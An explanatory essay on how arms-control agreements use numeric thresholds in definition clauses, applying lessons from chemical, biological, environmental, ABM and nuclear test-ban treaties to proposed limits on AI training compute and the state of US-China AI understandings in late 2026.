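# Numeric thresholds for dual-use AI activities in arms-control agreements

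## What a definition clause has to do

In arms-control agreements, states limit the research, production, possession or use of weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts these agreements by the stage at which they apply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the underlying technology. The landmine ban forbids states to produce or stockpile the weapon but doesn't restrict the technology. Other treaties cap how many weapons a state may hold, and some regulate only how armies use them in war. At every stage, negotiators have to write a definition clause that states what the agreement covers and what it doesn't.

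A definition clause is hardest to write for a dual-use technology, which has both permitted civilian uses and uses that an agreement restricts. Uranium enrichment is the standard nuclear example. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors, and the same kind of centrifuge can raise it to the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons. A chemical example is thiodiglycol, a solvent for dyes and inks that states have also used to make mustard gas. Similarly, an AI model that can find errors in software helps a company repair its own code and helps an intruder break into someone else's. Uranium and thiodiglycol need further processing before they become weapons, but the model may need no changes because the same file can serve both users.

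An outright ban on any of these would take away the electricity, the dyes or the software along with the weapon, and few states would sign it. CNAS argues that AI, unlike landmines or missiles, has countless non-military applications, and that a ban on all its military applications is probably infeasible, though limits on particular uses may be possible. The CNAS study deals with weapons and has little bearing on how companies train models, but the argument is if anything stronger for training, because so much of it serves commercial ends.

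Negotiators therefore have to permit some forms of an activity and ban others. CNAS considers a clear line between them essential and warns that ambiguous agreements tend to end in widespread use of the weapon. Its examples of clear lines are "no gas" and the ban on permanently blinding lasers, neither of which includes a number. Words were enough because they named something that soldiers could recognise and mostly do without. The laser ban even allows "dazzlers", which blind an opponent only for a moment. Words work less well when the permitted and forbidden activities look alike from outside, and in such cases negotiators have often added a number. A centrifuge hall that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that makes bomb material, and a data centre training a customer-service model looks much like one training a model for cyberattacks.

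### Training runs, chips and FLOP

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. During training, a program repeatedly feeds data to the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run is one continuous stretch of this work, and for the largest models it lasts weeks or months. The first large run, on a broad mass of text and other data, gives the model its general ability. In post-training, developers then adjust the model on smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning), or have it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever scored well (reinforcement learning).

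A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to set or adjust its parameters. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a speed, and relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relates to kilometres. The difference matters to a drafter because a limit in FLOP applies to a piece of work, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a machine.

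The machines are AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. The usual reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, with a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits; less precise numbers speed up arithmetic). Large runs often reach only about 40 per cent of the peak, because chips sit idle while data moves between them. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁶ in nearly ten months. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ in a month.

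The training compute of well-known models is only partly public, and these figures are all estimates. OpenAI put GPT-3 (2020) at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Meta put the largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) at about 4 × 10²⁵. OpenAI published no figure for GPT-4 (2023). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimates rest on indirect evidence, such as the size of a company's cluster and the length of the run, so they could be some way off. Even so, training compute grew more than a thousandfold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

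### The parts of a clause

A definition clause on AI training might read as follows. The wording and the figures are invented.

> Each Party shall notify the other Parties at least 60 days before any person under its jurisdiction trains an AI model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count covers all training of the model, including post-training, whenever and wherever it takes place. This duty does not apply to models trained solely for weather forecasting or medical research. The Parties shall review the figure every year and may change it by consensus.

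The *activity* here is training, but it could have been owning a large number of chips, offering a model to the public, or using one in war. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company provides a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then examine the training data and the algorithms. A developer that releases a model's parameters for anyone to download may not clearly count as providing a service. The invented clause would cover that developer, as well as a company that trained a large model and kept it to itself, but it would miss every dangerous use of a model below the threshold.

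The *unit* is FLOP, a proxy for what the parties fear, which is what the trained model can do. A company has to plan its compute before it starts training, so it can know in advance whether the duty applies. This kind of practicality seems to matter. According to CNAS, states at first kept to early twentieth-century limits on submarines and on the bombing of cities, but gave up once it became clear how hard the limits were to follow in war. The *number*, 10²⁶, determines whom the duty falls on. By the estimates above, it would have applied to Grok 4 but not to GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. In this clause, crossing the threshold triggers only a notification, but a treaty could add higher thresholds on the same scale, with inspection at one and prohibition at another.

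The *counting rule*, the sentence that specifies what goes into the total, can determine whether training passes the threshold. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the first run and 4 × 10²⁵ on post-training. Neither stage passes 10²⁶, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Without the second sentence of the clause, the company could argue that it had conducted two separate, smaller training runs. If the rule counted each calendar year separately, a company could also start a ten-month run in August on the 10,000-chip cluster described above and stay under the limit in both years.

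The exemption comes next, and it brings back the dual-use problem. Weather models seem harmless enough, but a model trained on proteins to develop new medicines may also help someone design a toxin. "Solely for medical research" is a qualitative term that no measurement can settle, so a foreign inspector has to infer the company's intent. Exemptions by purpose have long produced lines that are hard to defend on principle. As CNAS notes, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot-control agents on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use them on an enemy.

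The clause includes a *revision procedure* because a given level of capability takes less training compute as methods and data improve. If the compute requirement halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at signature would need an eighth of that three years later and would fall well below the threshold with its capabilities unchanged. The annual review is meant to deal with this, but changes require consensus, so any party can block them, including a party whose companies benefit from the outdated figure.

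The drawback of such a clause is its length. CNAS holds that simplicity is key, and cites legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's finding that a ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and clearly defines what is permitted. A single figure such as 10²⁶ is simple in that sense, but the sentences around it are less so, and each gives a reluctant party something to dispute. Drafters still need those sentences, because the figure is easy to evade without a counting rule and goes out of date without a revision procedure.

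### Where things stand in late 2026

No agreement in force limits AI training. Thresholds for training compute exist in domestic and European Union law and in unofficial proposals such as the MIRI draft agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team published that draft in November 2025 as an example of a treaty led by the United States and China. The two governments themselves have agreed only to much looser terms.

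During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, and maintains that both leaders agreed to the wording, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" in its account, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the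 same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. These are three different activities, and each would need its own clause. In mid-November the channel was still not operational, and officials relied on direct contact with one another (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, citing Reuters).

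Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. As quoted in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke at one point of human involvement in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and at another of only "major" military actions and operations. No text settles which he meant, since neither side put the understanding into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi spoke more generally, calling for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

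"Major" and "involved" are qualitative terms. The governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, illustrates the question of how much participation is enough with a commander who might approve a whole operation once or might have to confirm every strike. It also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

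Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of these understandings, as reported, contains a numeric limit. Even a precise version of the one on military decisions would not restrict training, because it concerns what armies do with a finished system.

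The prospects for anything firmer soon look poor. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Reports from the last week of November mention no further agreement on AI. The two presidents are due to meet again in December at a Group of 20 gathering in Florida, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

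Trump and the leaders of six US technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and is not an agreement between states. It sets out four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee. It specifies no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. The author, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, writes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe"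 and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. An executive order issued on the day of the signing directed the government to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November.

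## Prohibitions written in words, and how some acquired numbers

Laboratories and factories handle germs and toxic chemicals every day, and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons separate permitted from forbidden work mainly in words. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has 189 parties, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. In Article I, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The article gives prophylactic purposes (such as vaccination) and protective ones (such as testing masks) as examples. A separate paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

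Article I lists no germs and sets no weight limit, so the legality of a stock depends on the reason for holding it. A party that keeps a virulent strain of anthrax can argue that it needs the strain to test a vaccine. It can justify a larger quantity by saying that it has more animals to test or more detectors to calibrate. Few people would believe that a hundred kilograms of dried spores served a vaccine programme, but the article doesn't set the amount at which that explanation stops being credible. A party can also describe early work as research, which is not among the activities Article I names.

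The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, defines chemical weapons mainly by their intended purpose. Article II classes toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Chlorine at a waterworks is legal because disinfecting water is a permitted purpose and the amount fits the number of households, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army intends to release it over a town.

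Under the biological convention, an accuser has to argue that a stock has no justification. The chemical convention counts a stock as a weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose, which seems to put more of the burden on the holder. It also requires quantities to fit that purpose, which gives inspectors something to check besides intent. If a factory claims to make ink from thiodiglycol, they can compare its purchases with its ink sales. But the convention doesn't specify a ratio, so the factory can still dispute the comparison by citing spoilage or a large order expected next year.

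Drafters accepted this imprecision because no list can include agents that nobody has invented yet, or that a rival has kept secret. Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s, and none of them appeared in the Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, when states signed it. The ban still covered them because Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The schedules are only for verification. When attackers used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, other governments could call it a chemical weapon without amending the Convention. The parties added Novichok agents to the schedules a year later.

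The weakness of a purpose test is that intent is hard to prove, as the Soviet biological programme shows. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons work, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility. The US government suspected an accident with a weapon agent. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. *Soviet noncompliance*, a US government report from the 1980s, includes biological and toxin weapons among its charges, but the dispute lasted until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

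The wording was only partly to blame. The Convention provides for no inspectors, so a limit in kilograms would have achieved little without anyone to weigh the stock. A small sample can also grow into a large stock quickly, so a limit on what a party holds would not have covered what its fermenters could produce. Still, the purpose test made denial easier, because an accuser who could prove that a facility grew anthrax would also have had to show what the anthrax was for.

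### "Specifically designed"

Some treaties instead judge an object's purpose by its design. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this test to hardware, covering munitions and equipment only if they were specifically designed for chemical weapons. This is presumably because it is easier to tell the purpose of a shell that bursts to release gas than that of a drum of chlorine. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons uses the same phrase. Article I prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several, so a manufacturer can't avoid the ban by adding a second function. The protocol protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses.

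A design test is easier to apply than a purpose test because engineers can examine a laser's power, wavelength and aiming system, which don't depend on what the buyer intends. However, the test leaves out harm that the designer did not plan, so a range-finder that happens to blind a soldier falls outside the ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the report that contains the MIRI draft agreement, note that the laser protocol doesn't try to stop anyone from testing a blinding laser weapon or making one by accident. They consider this too weak for AI, since a developer might create a dangerous system without meaning to. A design test is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer can truthfully say that it wasn't designed for any particular use.

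### "Widespread, long-lasting or severe"

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, for example to cause an earthquake or a tsunami. It applies only if the effects on another party are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a set of Understandings defines these terms. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. The definition of "severe" has no number and covers serious harm to people, natural or economic resources, and other assets. Since the Convention joins the terms with "or", an artificial drought over fifty square kilometres would qualify if it lasted a season.

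The negotiators agreed on these meanings along with the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1975, and the following year the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, produced a modified text and Understandings on four of its articles. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* calls the Understandings an integral part of the Convention but also says that the Convention does not incorporate them. They appear in the negotiating record and in the conference's report to the General Assembly. The ICRC treats them as outside the Convention.

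This matters because the usual rules for interpreting treaties rank these materials differently. An interpreter must consider an agreement that all the parties made in connection with a treaty, but uses the negotiating record only to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity. A government accused of devastating 150 square kilometres could cite the Understandings in its defence, and its accuser could reply that they were never treaty law. The government would probably win that argument, because "widespread" is ambiguous enough to justify consulting the record. The figure is therefore persuasive but not strictly binding. It is also not very precise, since "several hundred" could mean 200 or 900.

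A number that defines a word in one treaty also does not carry over to another treaty that uses the same word. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment, and damage must meet all three conditions. The drafting records indicate that "long-term" means a decade or more. On that reading, even the destruction of the French battlefields in the First World War fell outside the prohibition. Drafters who borrow a familiar phrase for a new treaty would be wise to state the number again.

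The numbers didn't end the argument over the Convention's scope either. UNODA records that attempts to clarify or remove the three terms failed in the original negotiations and at later review conferences. Legal scholars have disagreed mainly about which techniques count. Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, and the wells burned for months. One view is that the Convention would not cover such an act because Iraq was not manipulating a natural process. Others hold that burning and poisoning can qualify if the effects are large enough. Measuring area or duration can't settle this disagreement, because the negotiators attached numbers to the size of the effect but left the definition of the technique in words.

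### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against strategic ballistic missiles, which could strike the other country's territory. Both governments could still build defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Although the permitted and restricted defences were all military, the drafting problem was similar to that for dual-use technology, because an interceptor or radar built for permitted work might also do the restricted work. Under Article VI, each party promised not to give its other defences the ability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither strategic missiles nor the testing phrase (Congressional Research Service, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, 2000).

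The negotiators agreed on a numeric limit for certain radars but not for testing. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the record that accompanied the treaty, limits those radars to a "potential" of three million, which is the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres. The heads of both delegations initialled that figure. On testing, the record contains only a statement by the US delegation, which said it would regard an interceptor as tested in an ABM mode if, for instance, the interceptor flew against a target on the trajectory of a strategic missile, or climbed higher than defence against aircraft required. The Soviet delegation did not join this statement, so it announced how the United States would judge Soviet tests but did not bind the Soviet Union.

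The United States had its own figures for testing. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told the Senate in 1972 that tests outside the treaty should stay below a target speed of 2 kilometres per second and an interception altitude of 40 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government used these limits, known as the "Foster box", only to decide which of its own tests needed closer legal review, and did not treat a faster or higher test as a breach. Such a number has no force in international law, but it can make a government's conduct more consistent.

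In 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition of testing in the Standing Consultative Commission, the body in which they discussed compliance. The *Agreed Statement* defines testing by function and sets no speed, range or altitude. It covers testing to determine whether a component can counter strategic missiles, even if the interception fails. A radar qualifies if it tracks a strategic missile and guides an ABM interceptor towards it. The definition is partly circular, since a launcher qualifies by launching an ABM interceptor and an interceptor can qualify by leaving an ABM launcher under the guidance of an ABM radar. It exempts several kinds of radar, including those for early warning and for tracking objects in space, and leaves other ambiguities about radars to the Commission. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) recorded for the US side that both governments would apply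 the definition from the day their commissioners initialled it.

The disputes continued in the 1980s. *Soviet noncompliance* has separate entries on the ABM capabilities of modern Soviet air-defence missiles and on the concurrent testing of ABM and air-defence components, which the parties had promised in 1978 to avoid at shared test ranges. *Soviet SALT Cheating*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, an advocacy organisation, alleges that the Soviet Union repeatedly tested air-defence missiles in an ABM mode above 100,000 feet (about 30 kilometres). That height is below the ceiling of the Foster box, so a test just above 100,000 feet would not have prompted a Pentagon review on altitude alone, and the agreed definition contained no figure that either side could use to settle the matter.

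The question became urgent for Washington after the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia and the existing defences performed poorly. The United States wanted to build better theatre missile defences (defences against missiles of less than strategic range) and to be sure that the treaty didn't cover them. The only available standard dated from 1972, when the parties had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of just 1,400 kilometres as strategic because a submarine can approach an enemy's coast. That standard was out of date by the 1990s, because the superpowers had retired such missiles and China had a theatre missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometres. A defence against the CSS-2 could therefore have fallen under the treaty.

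Washington proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The CSS-2 missile reportedly reaches about 5, and modern strategic missiles at least 7. Moscow wanted a threshold of 3, based on what an interceptor could do whether or not it had been tested, because it feared that an untested capability could still weaken its nuclear deterrent. It also proposed limiting the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres per second, which would have allowed the US Army's most advanced system, at a reported 2.8, but ruled out two options for a naval system, at 4 to 4.8.

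The negotiations began in late 1993 and ended with two agreed statements in September 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), the parties deem a theatre defence not to have been tested in an ABM mode if its tests meet three conditions:

- The interceptor flies no faster than 3 kilometres per second.
- The target flies no faster than 5 kilometres per second.
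- The target has a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres.

The statement also includes counting rules. The speed limits apply throughout the flight, and the parties measure speed relative to the Earth. They treat any space-based interceptor as faster than 3 kilometres per second, whatever its actual speed. A missile that a party has tested even once against a ballistic target counts as an interceptor in all its launches.

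Meeting the conditions guarantees compliance, but exceeding 3 kilometres per second is not in itself a violation. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts misread the figure as a speed limit. Faster interceptors come under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), which applies the same limits to targets and bans space-based interceptors. It does not settle whether a faster system complies with the treaty, so each government still had to judge that for itself under the 1978 definition. Some Russian observers argued that the duty to consult gave Moscow a say before the United States could deploy a faster system, but the Clinton administration denied this. The numbers therefore removed doubt mainly about the slower systems, on which the parties were already close to agreement.

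The agreed figures never took effect. Both statements were to enter into force together with a memorandum on which states had succeeded the Soviet Union as parties. Bill Clinton's administration promised to submit all three documents to the Senate, where many members opposed the treaty itself, but left office without doing so. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The limits on targets had some standing in American law, because Congress had used the same figures in its defence legislation for 1996 to describe a test that would bring a system under the treaty. In a joint statement printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), Clinton and Yeltsin also gave less formal assurances that neither side had plans for land-based or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5. These were statements of intention,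 which either government could revise.

The contrast with the Environmental Modification Convention suggests that numbers are easier to agree on early. Its negotiators chose an approximate figure for "widespread" before any state was known to depend on weapons near that threshold. The ABM figures came 25 years after the treaty, when engineers could say which programmes each proposal would permit. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give some reason to set numeric thresholds for AI training when a treaty is written rather than wait for a dispute.

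### Superintelligence as a forbidden aim

The central prohibition in the MIRI draft agreement is also written in words. Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An inspector could not use this definition to classify a model, because nobody can run the decisive test. A weaker test, such as a simulated attack, would leave governments arguing about what the result implied, and a developer accused of building a superintelligence could always reply that its model would fail in a real attempt.

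The draft therefore requires the parties to presume that AI development has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it exceeds the draft's training limits without explicit authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's technical authority. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, has a version of the treaty with the same definition and presumption but a different name for the authority.

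Like the general purpose criterion, the presumption connects quantity with intent, but it gives quantity much more weight. Inspectors under the chemical convention treat an unexplained tonne of precursor as evidence about purpose, and the holder may be able to explain it. Under Article II of the draft, the amount of compute alone determines the presumed purpose. If a hospital group trained a model on X-ray images with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft's limit, without asking for authorisation, the parties would have to treat the group as if it were trying to build a superintelligence, even though nobody would believe that it was. The group could have applied for an exception beforehand, since the draft allows the technical body to authorise larger runs for medical technology and some other activities, but Article II gives it no way to rebut the presumption afterwards.

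The training run would be illegal even without the presumption, because Article IV of the draft bans runs above the limit whatever their aim. The presumption adds a link to Article I, which commits parties not to engage in or permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. A government whose laboratory exceeded the limit could not defend itself with an innocent explanation of the kind Soviet officials gave for Sverdlovsk. This is an advantage where delay is dangerous, but a laboratory that carelessly miscounts its FLOP receives the same label as a secret state project. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, so the label could have serious consequences.

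The presumption doesn't apply below the limits, even to a laboratory that openly aims at superintelligence. An accuser would have to rely on the draft's qualitative terms, such as "materially advance" in Article I or the definition of dangerous AI activities as those that "substantially increase the risk" of superintelligence. These terms cover methods that nobody has invented yet, roughly as the definition of a toxic chemical covered Novichok agents. Scher and colleagues chose a broad definition of AI for a similar reason, and admit that it may be too broad. But a new method that needed far less compute would fall outside the presumption, and they expect the agreement would then need an update.

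They also argue that numeric caps prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. The ABM case supports this only in part. The 1997 figures would have settled whether slower interceptors complied, but the parties spent almost four years disputing the figures before agreeing on them. The First Agreed Statement also differs from the MIRI presumption in what its numbers establish. It would have treated a party that stayed below them as compliant, while leaving open whether one that exceeded them was in violation. Under the MIRI presumption, unauthorised training above the limit counts against a party, but staying below it gives no comparable assurance about intent.

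The presumption would work better as a purpose test if a developer could rebut it. The draft already requires parties to submit the code and data for large training runs, so inspectors could ask, as under the chemical convention, whether the type and quantity fit the stated purpose. The hospital group would probably pass, because a model trained only on X-ray images is unlikely to plan anything. The answer would be much less clear for a model trained on general text.

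## Caps, quantities and tiers in existing treaties

Scher and colleagues claim that numeric caps prevent disputes over wording, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as support. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. That limit, equal to the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT, was roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody disputed what "150 kilotons" meant, but the two governments argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it, because each had to estimate the other's yields from far away.

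### A cap on performance: 150 kilotons

The 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests came out of a few days of bargaining, mostly within the US government. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Richard Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets replied, Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150, having learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the highest prevailed because it interfered least with US weapons programmes. The cap also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site where it had apparently conducted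 tests of up to about 3,000 kilotons.

Both sides could test above the cap until it began to apply in 1976. The United States used the two-year delay to test prototypes at two to seven times the threshold, which later allowed it to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles. Scher and colleagues write that the treaty's purpose and effect was to hinder the development of larger "city buster" warheads, at least somewhat. That may be true of later designs, but the delay undid much of the cap's effect on the warheads then being developed.

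The counting rule applied to each weapon test separately and set no yearly total, so a party could test as often as it liked. It also allowed for mistakes, since designers can't predict a yield exactly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet side first raised the idea of this allowance. The two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. "Slight" and "unintended" are qualitative terms, so the parties had to interpret them as well as apply the numeric limit.

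Measuring the yield was harder. An underground explosion compresses the rock around it and sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. At a distant station, a seismologist reads off the largest swing in the first few seconds (A, in billionths of a metre) and the duration of one cycle (T, in seconds), and calculates:

> magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + C

C is a correction for distance. The seismologist averages the results from many stations and converts the average into a yield, using a formula based on explosions whose yields are known. In the 1970s the United States knew the yields of its own tests and some French ones, but not of Soviet tests. In a 1988 study of seismic monitoring, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, identified this lack of Soviet yields as the source of the problem. The rock deep under Nevada is hot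 and absorbs much of a P wave. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cooler and absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size there produces a stronger signal.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, with the yield Y in kilotons:

> Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
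>
> Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08, which corresponds to about 470 kilotons in the Nevada formula. An analyst who used the Nevada formula without a correction would have mistaken a legal Soviet test for one at three times the limit. Conversely, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.68, which would correspond to only 44 kilotons at Semipalatinsk.

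A report from the US National Academies quotes a second pair of formulas that also correct for the test site. They convert a magnitude of 6.08 at Semipalatinsk to about 130 kilotons, so two published formulas for the same site differ by almost 20 kilotons near the cap.

#### The charges against the Soviet Union

US seismologists had known since 1965 that the sites differed. That year the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. But when the 150-kiloton cap took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. Jimmy Carter's administration later protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the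 data suggested because it did not want to underestimate any Soviet test. This made a legal test near the cap more likely to look like a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Van der Vink and Paine blame the cheating charges on the inadequate correction. They also argue that opponents of a complete test ban misused the uncertainty to delay one, so they are hardly neutral. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the charges to a failure to account for the geology. With the best available correction, the estimated yields of a few Soviet tests still exceeded 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain.

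The size of that random error was disputed. US officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of appearing to exceed 600. A government planning to cheat couldn't know in advance which way the error would go. Seismologists could have reduced the error by measuring other kinds of wave as well. If each of n independent methods is accurate to a factor of two, together they are accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√n), about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

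The treaty included a remedy for the systematic error. After ratification, each party would give the other the true yields of two tests in each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But some US senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and successive presidents had their own reasons not to press for a vote. Without ratification, the parties exchanged no data until June 1988. By then the head of the US arms control agency was defending the finding of "likely" violations on the ground that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, in effect treating a lack of proof of Soviet compliance as evidence of violation.

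Ronald Reagan's administration preferred to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. In 1988 the two governments tried the method in a Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion at each country's test site. A White House statement of 17 August (Reagan Library, 1988) says the purpose was to make it easier to agree on effective verification of the 1974 treaty.

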